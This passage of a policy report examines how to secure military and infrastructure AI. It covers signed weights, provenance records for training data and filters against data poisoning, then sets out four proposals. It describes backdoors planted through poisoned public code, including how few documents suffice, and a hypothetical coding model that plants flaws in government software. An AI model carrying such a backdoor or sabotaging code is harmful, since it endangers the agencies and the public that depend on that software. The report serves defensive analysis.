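A buyer can already verify that a model is the one its developer released by checking its hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash completely. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible.

For a model, the process would go like this:

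1. Several authorised people at the developer approve a finished version, so that no single insider can release one.
2. The developer computes the hash of the weights and signs it with a secret digital key.
3. The buyer computes the hash of the copy it received and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches.
4. The computers that run the model repeat the calculation from time to time, in case someone has swapped the weights since.

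If an intruder replaces the model on the way to a classified network, step 3 fails. If the swap happens later, step 4 should catch it, unless the intruder also controls the computer that reports the result. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore ideally have the hardware perform the check. They also point out that an attacker could leave the weights alone and change the model's standing instructions, for instance by adding a backdoor's trigger, so those instructions need a signature too.

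A signature cannot show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. Hashes are also little help during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no correct version to compare them with. Developers could save a copy at every step so that auditors could look for tampering later, but one copy of a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each is two terabytes. If training took 500,000 steps, an invented but plausible number, the copies would fill a million terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would need only 1,000 terabytes, but would leave gaps in which someone could tamper.

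### Records of training data

Hashes can protect training data in a similar way. When a developer collects a document, it records the document's web address, hash and time of collection. If an AI wrote the text, the developer also records which model. It then logs every filter and edit, notes which documents were used to train each model, and keeps these records on storage that nobody can overwrite. The developer can later recompute the hashes to check whether anyone has altered the collection.

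This protects well against an insider who slips poisoned examples into a private dataset, since the altered files would no longer match their recorded hashes. But it wouldn't have stopped the attack in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, because the poison was already in the public repositories when the company collected them, so every hash would match. The records would still shorten the investigation, because once someone had identified a poisoned repository, the developer could look up which models were trained on it.

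Filters have to catch the poisoned text that other measures miss, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good they would need to be. They start from the finding that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, can be enough for a simple backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs 1,000 times as much, or 250,000 documents, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. A stricter filter also discards clean text, and wrongly rejecting 1% of it would lose the developer a trillion tokens.

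### Banerjee and Aarne's four proposals

One proposal is for the US government to test AI companies' defences by attacking them, with the companies' consent. The exercises would be based on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team exposed serious weaknesses in military and civilian networks using only publicly available tools. Intelligence staff would try to break into AI companies, while private specialists would try to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

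Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to test the poisoning of public pre-training data, the method the attackers use in their 2028 scenario. Such an attack succeeds only if the poison survives the whole training process, so a realistic test would put a real training run at risk. If the attack worked and the company couldn't undo it, the company might have to restart the run at enormous cost.

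The second proposal is a set of voluntary standards from NIST, the US standards institute, with three levels of protection:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their people | Their budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | About 1,000, for several years | Nearly $1 billion |

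The 2028 attackers would probably belong in the bottom row. Banerjee and Aarne would write that level last, because some of the technology it requires doesn't exist yet.

The third proposal is for the Department of Homeland Security to run a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies warn each other about attacks. The White House had already proposed a similar centre, but for infrastructure operators that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Developers would also need legal protection, since competition law may not clearly allow rivals to exchange details of poisoning attempts. Such a centre might be the best defence against one set of poisoned repositories reaching several companies' models, because the first company to notice could alert the others.

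The last proposal is for three research programmes at agencies such as DARPA. One would look for hidden behaviour in models, another would secure the systems that train them, and the third would develop ways to get useful work from a model that nobody fully trusts. The third programme could help with all four routes, because limits and monitoring around a model don't depend on how someone manipulated it. Apart from that programme, the proposals do almost nothing about false data, because they were designed to protect models.

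### Two test cases

In one hypothetical case, an intruder with a stolen login marks a school as a barracks in the Pentagon's target database. In another, a leading company releases a coding model that, after training on poisoned public code, plants flaws in government software.

| Measure | Planted target record | Poisoned coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | No help, since no model has changed | No help, since the developer signs the poisoned model |
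| Records of training data | No help | Help to trace the poison after discovery |
| Section 1513 contract rules | Probably don't apply | Apply if the Pentagon acquires the model, not if only a contractor uses it |
| Cyber monitoring in the House bill | Might notice the intruder | No help |
| Incident reporting in the House bill | Only if staff consider it an AI incident | Would warn other offices after discovery |
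| Limits on agents' permissions | No help if a person's login made the change | Little help |
| NIST-style security levels | No help | Make it harder to study the company's filters |

The incident programme might not have covered the Minab strike. It would deal with problems that stem from AI systems, and investigators found no fault in Maven. An office that classed the strike as a data error could reasonably decide not to report it.

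The techniques for protecting training data would also work for target records. Each entry could carry the date of its source image and the digital signatures of two analysts, and Maven could refuse to list a site as a target without them, so the intruder would need two logins. This would not have saved the school at Minab, because its outdated entry would have carried valid signatures. The school might have been saved if signatures expired after two years unless someone looked at a new image, provided that commanders couldn't override the expiry as they overrode the warnings about old intelligence. Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 requires anyone to look at a recent image before a strike.

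The biggest gap in the rules on poisoned models is in ordinary software. US guidance gives a waterworks that buys a control program no right to know which model wrote it, and the supplier may not have kept a record. If the model's developer announced nine months later that the model was corrupt, the waterworks wouldn't know whether its program was affected. Recording which model and version wrote each change would take little effort and would let the waterworks check.

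### Cost, speed and secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their security measures slow engineers down, which is why companies avoid them. Splitting the work on data filters between teams, for example, keeps any one insider from learning the whole system, but it can also make the filters worse. CISA and its partners recommend test equipment, regular audits and staged attacks on AI systems, but a small operator such as a town's water department can hardly afford these. The cheapest way for such an operator to follow the guidance may be to take its suggestion and first consider whether an established technology would do the job.

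Delay in war is a stronger objection to some checks than to others. Computing the hash of a two-terabyte model takes under seven minutes if the computer reads five gigabytes a second, but testing a new model properly may take weeks, and checking a target against fresh imagery can take days. The hash check protects only against swapped weights, and there is no known military case of that.

Agencies can revise voluntary guidance faster than Congress can amend a law, and operators can adapt it to their own plants. But nobody checks whether operators follow it, and they face no penalty for ignoring the advice to keep AI agents away from sensitive work. Government contracts could fill part of that gap, as section 1513 intends, because a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has to accept its terms, though those terms won't cover a waterworks whose suppliers don't sell to the Pentagon.

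Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to dismiss. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of the government's test attacks classified so that enemies can't use them as a guide, and they would share only anonymised lessons. That is sensible for the details of a weakness, but it doesn't justify hiding whether the Pentagon has written its policy, how many AI systems it has assessed or how many failed. The 2026 act handles secrecy better in its section on autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon waives its own review rules for such a weapon, it must explain why to Congress within 30 days in an unclassified notice, with any secret details in a separate annex. Congress could ask for the reports on AI security in the same form.
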